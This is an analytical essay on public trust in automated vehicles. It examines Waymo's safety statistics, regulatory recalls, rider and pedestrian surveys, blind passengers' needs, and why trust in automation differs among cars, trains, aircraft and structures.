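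Waymo's cars often drive empty, which also affects the comparison because fewer people can be hurt. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 cars that crashed. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which covers crashes reported by all the driverless car companies, empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. The 81% reduction in injury crashes that Teoh and colleagues found therefore probably overstates how much safer a passenger is. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that its cars' own airbags have deployed 95% less often per mile than those of human-driven cars.

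According to Waymo's website, which has the most recent data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58).

The size of these reductions depends on which human crash rate researchers use for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.27. Waymo raised its figure to allow for unreported injuries and gave more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 47% below the lower figure. That comparison probably understates the reduction, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that people might never report.

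Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough for a comparison of deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, so a difference of one or two would greatly change the result. These comparisons also exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little.

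### What only the companies know

All these studies use the companies' own crash reports and Waymo's own count of its miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough data for outsiders to calculate how often its cars crash per mile.

The companies' crash descriptions may also favour them. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore used the points of contact to study the more serious rear-end crashes, and found that driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead only about an eighth as often as another vehicle struck them. For human drivers, the two figures are equal. The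 wording of the descriptions does not explain this result, because Jang did not rely on it for the rear-end comparison.

### Incidents that crash rates leave out

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped school bus with its lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November and filed a recall in December. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had worked (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

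Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA identified happened after the software update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The total number of incidents is not public. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. It reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

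The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it, because Waymo was expanding. For example, if there were 10 incidents in the 50 million miles before the update and 15 in the next 100 million, most would have happened after it, but the rate would have fallen by a quarter. A complete fix, however, would have left almost no incidents.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past ramp closures into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The NTSB is investigating a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

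Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, as saying that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". Such data is good for estimating how often the cars crash. But crash statistics don't include a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, so a video may be the best evidence of that problem. A single incident can also reveal more about a driverless car than about a human driver, because every car with the same software may make the same mistake.

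### Riders are more comfortable, but why?

Few people have ridden in a driverless car. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. Of those surveyed, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable. Among those who had ridden in one, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not.

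Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports a similar gap in the Transportation Heartbeat of America survey of 8,567 adults. Of those who had ridden in a self-driving car, 72% would feel comfortable riding in one alone, compared with 21% of those who had not. The figure for riders is much higher than Pew's, probably in large part because it includes people who were only "somewhat" comfortable. When both surveys include them, the figures for the whole population are close, at 23% for Pew and 25% for Transportation Heartbeat.

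It is tempting to conclude that a ride makes people comfortable. But people choose whether to ride, and those who already like the idea are more likely to try it. Applied to 1,000 adults, the Transportation Heartbeat percentages look like this:

| | Have ridden | Have not ridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable riding alone | 50 | 197 | 247 |
| Not comfortable, or neutral | 20 | 733 | 753 |
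| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The survey can't show how much of riders' greater comfort came from the ride and how much they already had, so Batur and Pendyala go too far when they write that experience "strongly shapes attitudes". If the ride never changed anyone's mind, comfortable people must have been nearly eight times as likely as the others to have taken one (50 of 247, against 20 of 753). That difference is large but not implausible, since people aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as people over 65. At the other extreme, if riders started out no more comfortable than anyone else, about 15 of the 70 were comfortable beforehand and the ride made another 35 comfortable.

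Studies that question the same people before and after a ride are better evidence. *Public attitude toward self-driving vehicles on public roads* (Liu and Xu, 2020) found that a ride made people with mixed feelings more positive. The Dutch ministry employees who tried partially automated cars came to trust them more on straight motorways and less on curves, so the effect of experience probably depends on what people see the car do. But people who volunteer for a test ride may be unusually open to changing their minds, and they may guess what the researchers hope to hear.

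A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could take 2,000 people who had never ridden in a driverless car and offer a free ride to half of them, chosen at random. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 accepted, and 31% of all those offered a ride later felt comfortable, compared with 25% of those not offered one. The offer would have raised the share who felt comfortable by 6 percentage points. If it affected only those who took the ride, the effect on them would be 6 ÷ 0.6, or 10 points. Comparing only the 600 riders with the group not offered a ride would bring back self-selection, because those 600 chose to ride.

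Even if rides do increase trust, that would not show that they make trust better calibrated. A rider who comes to trust Waymo more may end up closer to the level of trust its record justifies, but would probably have reacted the same way to a smooth ride in a much more dangerous car.

### Why people still want a steering wheel

About three in four people in the Transportation Heartbeat survey wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and riders were as likely to want this as everyone else. If roughly 75% of riders want manual control and 72% are comfortable riding alone, at least 47% must be in both groups. Many people evidently accept a car without usable controls but would prefer to have them.

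The wording of the question may explain part of this. People are asked to imagine that something has already gone wrong, and they give up nothing by agreeing. They might answer differently if the controls made the ride more expensive or let a drunk passenger take the wheel.

Many people also trust their own driving more than anyone else's. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a poll of 1,112 US adult citizens, 72% thought a car they drove themselves was safer than a driverless one, and 65% said the same of a car driven by an average person. People may also distrust driverless cars because they expect them to fail in unusual situations. When asked about the disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59% of respondents chose technical malfunctions and 53% chose difficulty with unexpected situations.

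Manual control would seldom help in a sudden emergency, because a passenger who has been reading would respond even later than a driver who is supposed to be watching the road. It could help more when a car is stuck and there is plenty of time, but a remote assistant or a pull-over button could also help then, without requiring the passenger to drive.

### Are Americans warming to driverless cars?

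YouGov had asked many of the same questions in two earlier polls, in March 2025 and September 2025.

| | March 2025 | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic about driverless cars | 26% | 25% | 32% |
| Worried about their use | 70% | 75% | 69% |
| Would feel safe as a passenger | 26% | 25% | 29% |
| Think a driverless car is safer than one driven by an average person | 6% | 7% | 7% |
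| Think widespread use would increase deaths and injuries | 34% | 42% | 34% |
| Have ridden in one, or would want to | 36% | 32% | 36% |
| Support driverless taxis in their own city or town | 25% | 24% | 31% |

With samples of this size, a change of less than about five points could easily be due to chance. Enthusiasm and support for local taxis rose by slightly more than that between the first poll and the last. Worry did not change, nor did the share of people who had ridden in a driverless car or would want to. Opinion on deaths and injuries appears to have improved since September 2025, but only to where it was in March. Americans may be warming to driverless cars a little, but the evidence comes from only two or three of the questions.

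If the increase in support is real, riding in driverless cars cannot explain most of it. The share of people who had ridden in one rose from 2% to 4%, so even if every new rider became a supporter, they would account for only two of the six points. Over the same period, the share who said driverless taxis were available in their city or town rose from 11% to 19%, so people may be getting used to seeing them.

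Most Americans seem to trust Waymo less than its safety record warrants, since only 7% consider driverless cars safer to ride in. But the poll asked about "a driverless car", and most companies have not published enough data for anyone to check their safety. Some respondents may also have been thinking of Teslas, which need a driver's supervision. A person could reasonably trust Waymo in Phoenix and withhold judgement about a company that does not publish its mileage.

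People's answers also depend on which risk they are asked about. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents. Only 9% considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating of any form of transport in the survey. But 23% considered them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. A woman going home alone at night might therefore choose a driverless taxi even if she thinks it more likely to crash.

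### People who did not choose the car

In YouGov's 2026 poll, 62% of respondents said they would feel unsafe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars, compared with 26% in a city without them. When asked about meeting a car at a crosswalk, 11% thought a driverless car was safer than one driven by an average person.

Waymo's figures again suggest otherwise. By June 2026, its cars had been in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with about 65. Kusano and colleagues also found significant reductions for both groups.

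The IIHS data cannot confirm these results because they include only one reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo could be much safer or much more dangerous for cyclists. The method also biases these comparisons against Waymo, because companies have to report even very minor contact with pedestrians or cyclists.

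Crash counts also omit the close calls that CNN found. A cyclist who has to swerve out of a Waymo's way has good reason to be frightened, even if nobody is hit.

Encounters on the street may be a fairer test of how experience affects opinion than rides, because people have less choice about them. In *Perceptions and expectations of autonomous vehicles*, Penmetsa and colleagues (2019) analysed a survey of pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, where companies were testing self-driving cars. Those who had encountered the cars expected greater safety benefits than those who had not. However, people who lived or worked near the test routes may have differed from the rest in other ways, and people who already liked the cars may have been more likely to notice them.

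More trust could also make pedestrians less careful. In the Transportation Heartbeat survey, about one in five people said they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one. People who had ridden in a self-driving car were about three times as likely to say so as those who had not. This willingness may be reasonable at a crosswalk, but it would be dangerous for someone who stepped out too late for any car to stop, or who mistook a partially automated car for a driverless one.

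Because bystanders cannot refuse the risk individually, many want a collective say. Three in four people in the same survey thought communities should have a voice in how AI is used in transport. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 71% wanted more regulation of driverless cars, and 51% opposed driverless taxis in their own city or town.

### Passengers who cannot drive

Most people compare a driverless car with driving themselves, but someone who is blind has to compare it with a bus or a lift from somebody else. Bennett and colleagues surveyed 211 people who were blind or had low vision, and found that hopes of independence made them more willing to use driverless cars, while worries about safety and cost made them less willing.

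Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, took 16 such people for rides on real roads in Australia. Most of them usually depended on buses, relatives or support workers. To imitate a driverless vehicle, the van's human driver did not speak to them. In group discussions, the participants expressed great initial "faith" in the technology. Faith was also the best predictor of early trust in Muir and Moray's milk plant. The participants may have been used to trusting drivers whose work they could not see.

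The study may overstate this faith. Before the ride, the researchers played a Waymo promotional video in which the head of an organisation for blind people explained why she used the service. The participants had also volunteered, and they rode with an experienced human driver, so their comments are better evidence of what they would want from a driverless car than of how much they would trust one.

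Participants had faith in the vehicle but still wanted to know during the ride what it was doing and what was around it. A sighted passenger whose car stops suddenly can see that a child has run into the road, but a blind passenger may not know whether the car has avoided an accident or broken down. Participants preferred spoken information to vibrations and other signals they could feel, which were of little use unless their meaning was obvious. They also wanted to be treated as competent and not to be interrupted constantly.

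Being able to ask the car why it has stopped or what is outside the door would help blind passengers more than a steering wheel, which would give them no control. Other researchers have studied how to help blind passengers find their car and avoid obstacles when they get out. A taxi driver can help with both, but a driverless car may leave a blind passenger to manage alone, even if it has an excellent crash record.

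## Why does trust differ between aircraft, structures and cars?

F-16 pilots came to trust software that takes over their jets, while most Americans would be uncomfortable in a driverless car. Only the pilot is trained and able to take over, so the difference in trust may reflect people's roles rather than the type of vehicle.

Much of the contrast disappears when people have the same role. Drivers who supervised a partially automated Toyota near Delft rated their trust in it about three-quarters of the way up the scale, so supervisors can trust cars too. Airline passengers felt less safe when they read that an autopilot was landing the plane in fog. These studies used different questions and scales, so researchers would have to ask the same people about several kinds of machine to find out how much difference remains between the fields.

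### Trains, cars and pilotless aircraft

YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a staff member on board. But most are uncomfortable about self-driving cars, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, although they tend to believe such cars will one day be as safe as those with human drivers.

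A general British liking for automation can't explain the Londoners' comfort with trains. In November 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, which covered cars, buses, trains and metros, found that Britons were the most wary and that 73% of them were uneasy about driverless cars.

Nationality explains little of the variation in people's attitudes to driverless cars. Ipsos' *Mobility monitor 2026* (2026) found people in 31 countries evenly split on whether they would feel safe in one, with Europeans and North Americans more likely to feel unsafe. But *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed a 29-country survey from 2024 and found that differences between countries accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes to driverless cars, robot surgery and job losses. Two people from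 the same country therefore differ almost as much, on average, as two people from different countries.

An older survey, probably from about 2019 since it included a question about what the roads would be like in 2039, compared more kinds of vehicle. These figures, from London Loves Business' *Britons lag behind rest of world in support for driverless cars*, show the share of people who were somewhat or very comfortable with each idea.

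| | UK | US | Singapore | Hong Kong | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless trains | 31% | 28% | 58% | 32% | 59% | 36% |
| Owning a driverless car | 26% | 28% | 35% | 19% | 66% | 28% |
| Driverless taxis | 23% | 25% | 29% | 15% | 55% | 25% |
| Driverless buses | 22% | 24% | 32% | 15% | 56% | 25% |
| Boats without a captain | 18% | 23% | 22% | 17% | 48% | 20% |
| Pilotless aircraft | 16% | 18% | 16% | 13% | 50% | 15% |

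In all six places, more people were comfortable with driverless trains than with driverless taxis. Pilotless aircraft came last everywhere except China, where boats came last. So people do not trust automation more in aircraft, at least when nobody is in the cockpit.

In Britain, the most acceptable vehicle in the table was only 15 points ahead of the least acceptable. Having a human driver seems to matter much more. In YouGov's May 2026 American poll, *Driverless Cars poll results*, 81% said they would feel safe as a passenger in a car driven by a person and 29% in a driverless one, a difference of 52 points. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different questions in different countries. But people may be calmer about airliners than about driverless cars largely because airliners still have pilots.

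### Air traffic control and driving

Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025), in *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, asked a representative sample of 988 British adults about both air traffic control and driving. Each participant read about software in one of three roles: a tool that analysed information for a human, a trainee that acted under human supervision, or a manager in control of everything. Participants rated their trust in the human and in the software from 1 to 10. They also said how much they would blame each for a failure, and how much they would still trust each after the problem was fixed.

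The table gives the researchers' estimates for software used as a tool.

| | Air traffic control | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the human | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| Trust in the software | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Trust in the human after a failure | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Trust in the software after a failure | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Blame for the human | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Blame for the software | 7.5 | 7.7 |

People trusted human controllers more than human drivers, but trusted the software about equally in both fields. The gap between human and software was wider in air traffic control, at 2.5 points compared with 1.8 for driving. Even after a failure, people trusted the human more than they had trusted the software before any failure.

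Giving the software more control changed average trust by about 0.3 points at most, far less than the gap between human and software. It affected blame more: people blamed the software more when it was a tool or a manager, but the human more when the human was supervising a trainee. This happened in both fields, so blame depended more on how responsibility was divided than on whether the machine directed aircraft or drove a car.

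According to the paper's discussion, trust in software fell more than trust in humans. The estimates support this only for driving, where trust fell by 1.2 points for the software and 1.0 for the human. In air traffic control, trust in the human fell slightly more. All the respondents were also reacting to short descriptions, and few members of the public have ever seen a controller at work.

### Students, cadets and older people

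Trust can also differ because different people use the machines. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016) gave 16 short stories about everyday automation to American students, cadets at the US Military Academy and older adults with an average age of about 70. In each story, a device either worked or failed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the story's character should trust the device.

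| Average trust | Students | Cadets | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Transport | 5.0 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Banking | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Health | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Devices that worked | 5.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Devices that failed | 3.5 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

Students and older adults trusted transport and consumer electronics more than banking and health, but the cadets' ratings did not differ significantly between fields. Only the students trusted working devices more than failing ones, so a researcher's conclusion about whether people adjust their trust to reliability would have depended on which group they tested.

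The cadets rated automation that only provided information higher than automation that made or carried out decisions, with averages of 5.8 and 3.5. The students showed no clear difference. Pak and colleagues suggest that military culture may explain the cadets' answers, but they did not measure it.

The results are limited evidence about whole fields, because the devices differed in much more than their field. The transport stories concerned a blind-spot alert, automatic braking, a speed-limit alert and satellite navigation, while the health stories included a pacemaker and an insulin pump. None of the transport devices replaced the driver, so the older adults' rating of 6.3 does not mean that they would trust a driverless taxi.

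### How the fields differ

Pak and colleagues took up Inagaki's 2006 argument that trust might vary between forms of transport because pilots have more training than drivers and more time to react. Aircraft, structures and cars also differ in several other ways.

| | Aircraft | Structures | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the system | Pilots supervise it, and passengers depend on it | Small teams supervise some systems, and residents or occupants depend on them | Drivers supervise some cars, and passengers ride in others with no driver |
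| Training | Years, with regular simulator practice | Specialist, but with few real emergencies to learn from | A driving test, usually with nothing on automation; none for passengers |
| Time to intervene | Often minutes, but seconds near the ground | Hours for a flood barrier, none for a damper in a tower | Often two or three seconds for a driver, and usually no chance for a passenger |
| Environment | Controlled airspace with few obstacles | A fixed site with rare extremes of weather or earthquakes | Open streets shared with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers |
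| Main safety evidence | Certification tests and a long operating record | Calculations and tests | Crash records, often from the companies themselves |
| Who investigates failures | Independent national investigators | Usually the owner or public agency, with an outside inquiry after a disaster | Police and companies, with federal or national investigators in selected cases |
| Whose interests are visibly at stake | Pilots share the passengers' danger, while airlines want lower costs | Residents want protection, while owners and shipping companies bear costs | Passengers want a quick ride, companies want revenue, and people on the street want to be safe |

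Because so many conditions differ between fields, a difference in trust alone does not show which condition caused it. Railways help to separate these conditions because a passenger on a driverless train has the same role as one in a driverless taxi, but the train runs on a fixed track, usually under the control of a public body.

None of these studies asked about flood barriers or buildings, so explanations of trust in structures remain largely untested.

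### Familiarity

People may be most comfortable with automation they have already used, and driverless cars are still new to nearly everyone. Singapore and Hong Kong had driverless metro lines by 2019, and in both places about twice as many people were comfortable with driverless trains as with driverless taxis. The ratio was much lower in the other four places. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since 1987, which may help explain the Londoners' answers. But people in dense cities also depend more on trains, so they may be comfortable with trains of any kind.

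Pak and colleagues' results fit less well with the idea that familiarity increases trust. The students and older adults in their study trusted banking technology less than transport technology, even though earlier research had found that both younger and older adults were more familiar with banking technology.

Mei and colleagues asked a separate group of 301 people how familiar they were with driving and with air traffic control. Participants rated their familiarity with driving at only 4.6 out of 10, hardly higher than their familiarity with air traffic control. This is strange, because 83% of them drove frequently or very frequently. They may have thought the question was about automated driving. If so, the result is weak evidence on whether everyday experience of driving affects trust.

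Experience with a vehicle is also different from experience with its automation. Many people have flown with an autopilot engaged without thinking about it, so years of flying may not have increased their trust in autopilots.

### Personal control

Drivers may distrust automation because it takes over a job they think they do well. *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows* (Huseyin, 2025) reports a Consumer Intelligence survey of more than 1,000 British drivers, in which 73% said they would trust their own judgement more than the car's systems. This resembles Lee and Moray's finding that operators kept control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the automation.

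But people also prefer a human driver when they would have no control in either case. When YouGov asked 1,000 British adults to choose between a driverless taxi and one with a human driver, at the same price and convenience, 85% chose the human. About half the people in Bautista and colleagues' survey were uncomfortable with a robot operating on them, although patients don't control the operation when a human performs it either.

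Driving their own car did not reassure people much either. In YouGov's American poll, 31% said they would feel safe driving their own car in a city with driverless cars, compared with 29% as a passenger in a driverless car and 27% as a pedestrian.

The British study of air traffic control can support either side. If losing control were the main problem, the gap between human and software ratings should be wider for driving, which most participants do themselves, but it was narrower. However, the software's rating was slightly lower for driving, as the control explanation would predict. The gap was wider for air traffic control because participants rated human controllers highly, which may reflect the controllers' expertise. Participants thought that a controller needs about four years of experience to become proficient and a driver about two.

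### A simpler environment

People may trust trains because trains encounter fewer unexpected situations. Buses are the best comparison because their passengers have no more control than train passengers and the same public authority often oversees both. In all six places in the older survey, people were more comfortable with driverless trains than with driverless buses, by margins from 3 points in China to 26 in Singapore. In a survey on the London Datastore, the city's public data site, the most common concern about robotaxis was how they would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies, which 48% mentioned.

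Aircraft are the exception, because people were more uncomfortable with pilotless aircraft than with driverless cars, even though aircraft meet far fewer obstacles and autopilots have flown them for decades. Mei and colleagues' 301 participants also preferred a human more strongly for air traffic control than for driving, although they rated air traffic control as less open to outside influences (4.8 against 6.2).

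Their paper says that people saw air traffic control as more uncertain than driving, which might explain this preference. However, air traffic control scored slightly higher than driving when the researchers asked how well past data could predict future events and how easy it would be to list every possible situation. Unless the researchers reversed the answers, people saw air traffic control as slightly *more* predictable.

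The severity of a failure may matter more. Participants rated the severity of the worst possible outcome at 9.3 out of 10 for air traffic control and 7.8 for driving. A train can usually stop when something goes wrong, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. But people were nearly as wary of boats without a captain as of pilotless aircraft, even though a boat can often stop.

### Confidence in institutions

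People may trust a machine because they trust the organisations that approve and operate it. Public bodies run many railways, while private companies run the new robotaxis. Only 17% of people in the London Datastore survey would trust those companies to collect and analyse personal data. This suggests suspicion, though someone might not trust a company with their data and still think its cars drive well.

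Clean Cities' *City dwellers committed to public transport, but ambivalent about robotaxis* (2026) reports that 83% of adults in nine European capitals supported more and better rail services, while opinion on autonomous vehicles was largely split. This is limited evidence about trust, because people may want more trains to get to work faster. Clean Cities also campaigns on urban transport, so it has a stake in the subject.

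Attitudes to buses are evidence against this explanation. Public authorities run or closely supervise most city buses, so people who trusted those authorities should have been more comfortable with driverless buses than with driverless taxis. But comfort levels for the two were within 3 points of each other in every place. Aviation is among the most strictly regulated industries, but that did not make pilotless aircraft acceptable. In Pak and colleagues' study, American civilians trusted consumer electronics more than banking or health technology, which the government regulates more.

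People may not know how strictly a government regulates each field, or may doubt that it regulates well. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to ask the same people how much they trust each regulator and each machine. Confidence in institutions could matter most for flood barriers, because residents have almost no direct experience of how the barriers perform.

### Perceived alignment

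In all six places, people were more comfortable with owning a driverless car than with riding in a driverless taxi, by 3 to 11 points. One possible reason is that a car someone owns might seem more likely to serve its passenger than a taxi run for a company's profit. But owners also decide how to maintain a car and who else can use it, so the difference might have nothing to do with whose interests the car serves. People were also no more comfortable with a driverless public bus service, which exists to serve passengers, than with the taxi.

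Older adults' high trust in transport devices could also reflect what they stand to gain from them. Pak and colleagues suggest that older people may welcome even imperfect technology if it helps them keep driving and stay independent, but the researchers did not ask participants about this.

Mei and colleagues came closer to measuring alignment by asking about honesty, meaning whether an operator reports its decisions without deceiving people or withholding information. Participants rated software 1.7 points below humans in air traffic control and 1.2 points below them in driving. The trust gap was also larger in air traffic control, which is consistent with perceived honesty affecting trust. But capability ratings followed almost the same pattern, so participants may simply have given higher ratings on everything to the humans they trusted.

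British respondents' greatest fear about driverless cars was job losses, according to Jervis (2026) in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*. Someone who worries about taxi drivers' livelihoods may oppose driverless taxis while believing they are safe, so this fear is better evidence of opposition to the cars than of distrust in them.

The Londoners' preference for a member of staff on board is the most suggestive result. An employee on the train shares the passengers' danger, as a pilot does, but could also stop a fight, help people leave a broken-down train or perhaps take over the controls. Researchers could separate some of these reasons by describing the same driverless train to people with no staff, with an attendant on board who cannot drive it, or with a remote operator who can. If the remote operator reassured people as much as the attendant did, shared danger would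 probably not be the main reason. If only the attendant reassured them, researchers would still have to find out whether passengers wanted someone who shared their danger or someone who could give practical help, such as opening the doors.
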